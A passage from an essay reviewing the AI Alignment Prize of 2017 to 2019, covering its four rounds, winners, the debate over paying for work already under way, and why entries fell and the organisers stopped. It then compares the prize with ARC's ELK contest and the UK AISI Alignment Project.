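Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the contest in January 2019 in *Announcement*, and several participants then described how the prize had affected them. Kosoy thought that without it she would probably not have written her research agenda, which won the third round, or would have written it much later. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems, but an essay seemed suitable for this prize. In hindsight she thought the agenda would have been worth writing even without the prize.

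Alexander Turner, who won prizes in the third and fourth rounds, by contrast did not mention the prize as a reason for his work. He developed his first winning idea in his spare time while researching molecule design and finishing his coursework. He spent perhaps five to ten hours a week on it over a few months, first for an internship application and then as a statistics project. A comment by Abram Demski prompted his next post, which took about 13 hours. Another commenter had considered writing more to win money, but did no extra work.

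One commenter suggested surveying the entrants, but nobody did, so this is the only evidence, and people who lost interest had less reason to comment. Still, in the two best cases, Garrabrant and Kosoy were both already working on alignment, and the prize mainly affected what they wrote up and when.

### What happened in the later rounds

| Round | Entry period | Entries | Prizes | Minimum pool advertised | Money awarded |
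|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | November to December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Two | January to March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Three | April to June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Four | July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The awards add up to $60,000. LessWrong gives the total as $50,000 but lists the same four amounts, so the lower figure looks like an addition error.

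In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave the first prize of $5,000 to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a paper on how learning agents can become misaligned. Garrabrant received $4,000 for several posts, each of which the organisers considered a small but noticeable step forward. Stuart Armstrong won $3,000 for work on the many ways human values can be under-defined, and Kosoy won $2,000 for a mathematical treatment of quantilisation. The last $1,000 went to Alex Zhu, the only winner with no affiliation, whose posts had started a surprising amount of good discussion.

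Only two people won in the third round. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) awarded Kosoy $7,500 for her agenda and Turner $2,500 for two posts about stopping an AI from causing harmful side effects. They attributed the drop in entries to the length of the round, and kept the fourth round open for five and a half months instead of two and a half.

The fourth round had two first prizes of $7,500. Turner won one for a method that penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Demski and Garrabrant shared the other for *Embedded Agency*, which covers agents that are part of the world they reason about. Ryan Carey received $2,500 for a post on corrigibility, and Wei Dai received the same for two posts on neglected safety problems. By then Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner had won eight of the 17 prizes.

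### Should the prize have paid for work already under way?

The award to Everitt and Hutter started the main argument about what the prize was for. One commenter thought that if the aim was to stimulate work that would not otherwise have happened, there was no point in giving the prize to a 67-page paper that was already in progress and happened to come out during the round. The organisers had praised the paper as a detailed and rigorous account that tied together a lot of earlier research, but those merits don't answer the objection.

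Christiano replied that he wanted a world in which people who do high-quality alignment work have plenty of money. If he paid only for work that the prize had caused, he would keep some money that would otherwise have gone to an alignment researcher, and he did not think this would help. He also expected the rule to create bad pressures. Every winner would need to make it look plausible that the prize had caused their work, and it would become very hard to find out what the prize had really caused. He already wished there was less pressure of this kind.

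Several others agreed with him. One pointed out that if the prize was meant to raise the prestige of useful alignment work, people had to trust that the judges were choosing the most useful entries, whatever had motivated the authors. Another thought an ideal prize would reward both usefulness and counterfactual impact, but could not see how to reward the second without strange side effects. The critic accepted that the boundary was fuzzy but maintained that this paper was clearly on the wrong side. When an organiser asked how a rule might draw the line, the answer was that there should be no explicit rule, because people would optimise for it. This was an example of Goodhart's law, the subject of the first winning entry.

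Christiano seems right that the judges should not have asked winners to prove counterfactual impact. The judges could not have checked the answers, and honest entrants would have lost to those with better stories. But Mowshowitz and Slepnev had launched the contest "to encourage more and better work", and his reply instead defended it as one part of a system that consistently funds good work. A prize can only serve that purpose if researchers expect it to continue, and this one ended nine months later.

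One commenter made a similar argument in January 2019. They agreed that paying top researchers for work they would have done anyway is, in itself, a waste of money. But they argued that the benefit comes later, once other talented people notice a stable source of rewards and work to reach that level, which might take more than a year. Expecting important new work within six months would mean assuming that alignment is fairly easy and that many people can contribute, and the commenter saw little reason to believe either.

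### Why did fewer people enter?

In March 2018, with several weeks left in the second round, Mowshowitz wrote that entries were arriving more slowly than in the first. He admitted that the organisers had not made it clear enough that the contest was continuing with a larger prize pool, and he worried that a second round would be less exciting than a first. The organisers had received 37 entries by the deadline, which closed most of the gap.

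Slepnev's main explanation was that the novelty had lasted for the first couple of rounds and then worn off. This is plausible and fits the numbers. Entries hardly fell after the first round, then fell by two-thirds between the second and the third, even though the third also accepted work posted since the start of January. But it doesn't explain why the novelty wore off then, when one would expect the biggest fall straight after the first round.

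He also thought the prize offered too little money and prestige, and that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. A commenter who worked on LessWrong had not entered because they expected to need about a month to produce a winning entry. Judging by the first round, they would have earned, on average, less than a twentieth of what Christiano's grants paid for that month. Low pay might explain why few people entered, but not why the number fell, since the minimum pool doubled after the first round and never went down. The fourth round drew only ten entries, even though it paid an average of $2,000 per entry, but nobody knew in advance that the organisers would pay so much.

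Slepnev doubted that more money would have helped. He thought ten times as much would attract mostly bad entries. One commenter replied that nobody had tried hard enough to find out, and that prizes might work much better if a productive researcher could expect to live on them.

Prestige mattered to some winners. Everitt called the prize inspiring and said, as Maxwell had, that the recognition was more important than the money. CHAI (2019), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, published a news item when Turner, its former intern, won in the fourth round. But Slepnev thought prestige was hard to create and would shrink along with the contest, because fewer entries would make winning less impressive, which would reduce entries further. A commenter objected that fewer entries also give each entrant a better chance of winning, so the number should settle somewhere above zero. The last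 two rounds don't settle the question. Total entries fell only slightly, from 12 to ten, but the monthly rate fell from about five to fewer than two because the fourth round was more than twice as long.

A more specific explanation is that the winners discouraged amateurs. One entrant suggested that about 30 people who would not normally work on alignment tried early on, then gave up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could write. The entrant had felt this way in the second round and would probably have stopped if the prize had been their only motivation. Another commenter stopped thinking about the contest because the winners were mostly well-regarded people who would have done their work anyway, and a third person had the same impression.

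This explanation has the most testimony behind it, and the timing fits, since the big drop followed the award to a long academic paper. But that is only one drop, and news of the winners can also encourage people, as the list did for the reader who took up alignment in January. The LessWrong commenter thought that every winner had worked on alignment full-time or had enough financial support to concentrate on it. Turner corrected this, saying that he had no research funding during the academic year and worked part of the time as a teaching assistant. An amateur could evidently still win, but people might not have realized this from the list of winners.

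After the third round, the organisers thought people needed more time, so they more than doubled the length of the next round, but they got two fewer entries. Some commenters wanted them to commit to several rounds in advance, because they thought people plan differently if they can rely on a reward for an idea that takes six months to develop. Mowshowitz and Slepnev had initially promised further prizes only if the first was successful, and afterwards they announced one round at a time, so nobody tested whether a firm commitment would have worked.

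### Why the organisers stopped

Slepnev suggested cancelling the prize, and the others agreed. His main reason was that it was no fun to work on a project that wasn't growing, even for an important cause, and he had no good ideas for changing it so that it grew. The work also took up the organisers' time, which LessWrong lists as one of the contest's bottlenecks.

Some readers were disappointed. One, a PhD student, had hoped that a little money and recognition would later motivate them to write up their ideas. Another asked why the organisers were giving up after so few rounds. This reader thought they would lose very little by making some of the suggested changes and cancelling only if nobody sent in anything worth a prize. The same reader thought the first two rounds might have raised expectations too high, and that the results of the last two were reasonable for a prize of this size.

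The case for continuing looks strong if the aim was to get good research. In the last round, the judges gave awards to four of the ten entries and paid out twice the minimum, more than in any earlier round, so they evidently did not think quality had collapsed. Slepnev's reason for stopping was the lack of growth, but a prize can be worth its cost without growing. However, it needs someone who wants to run it, and Slepnev no longer wanted to.

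Slepnev also changed his mind about how to spend the money. Turner's description of working on alignment in his spare time reminded Slepnev of his own start in the subject. He concluded that the money would probably be better spent on bringing more people in than on a prize for the best work. Beginners need gradual rewards, he wrote, "not one-shot high stakes", so a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better than a competition.

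Mentoring has limits too. Commenters replied that most people able to mentor were already doing so, and that money would not free up senior researchers, who also had research to do and grants to evaluate. They suggested that mentors take on teams instead of individuals, or that people from other fields teach general research skills. However, Kosoy offered about four hours a week and did not know how to tell newcomers, so at least some of the shortage arose because mentors and newcomers were not finding each other.

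The most detailed proposal was to split the prize in two. One prize would raise the prestige of the field, as well-known prizes do elsewhere. The other would provide income. It would be open all year and pay as soon as an entry or nomination met a certain standard, which the judges could adjust to their budget. They would subtract any salary, grant or other prize the author had already received for the work. This would have dealt with much of the dispute over Everitt and Hutter, who could have won the first prize without taking money from people who needed the second. The judges would also no longer have had to guess what an author would have done without the prize, because they would only have needed to know who had paid the author, which is fairly easy to find out.

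Mowshowitz promised to write up his own lessons and asked people to bother him if he had not done it within a month. People reminded him more than once, and a reader later looked through his posts since January without finding the write-up. It seems never to have appeared, so what is known of the organisers' thinking comes mostly from Slepnev's replies to comments.

### Later prizes and grants

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest on one problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is roughly how to get a machine learning model to answer straightforward questions honestly. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy, and ARC tested each proposal by looking for a situation in which the strategy would fail. Entrants therefore knew what they had to produce and how it could fail, while first-round entrants to the AI Alignment Prize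 had complained that they didn't know these things.

ARC judged an early batch of 30 proposals while the contest was still open. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that it awarded $70,000 for this batch and planned to publish summaries only after the final deadline, so early entrants gave less away to their rivals. ARC eventually received 197 proposals, about twice as many as the AI Alignment Prize attracted in all four rounds. It awarded 32 prizes and gave 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The clear question probably helped, but ARC also paid more than four times as much and ran its contest four years later, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the design.

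Governments have since started to fund alignment research on a much larger scale, mostly by paying for it in advance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with partners that included other governments, companies and charities. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project's first round drew over 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, while the programme's total funding rose to £27 million. Grantees don't have to risk a month's work on whether judges will like the result, as entrants to the AI Alignment Prize did, but they must pass two stages of assessment before they start, which would be demanding for someone with only a half-finished blog post.
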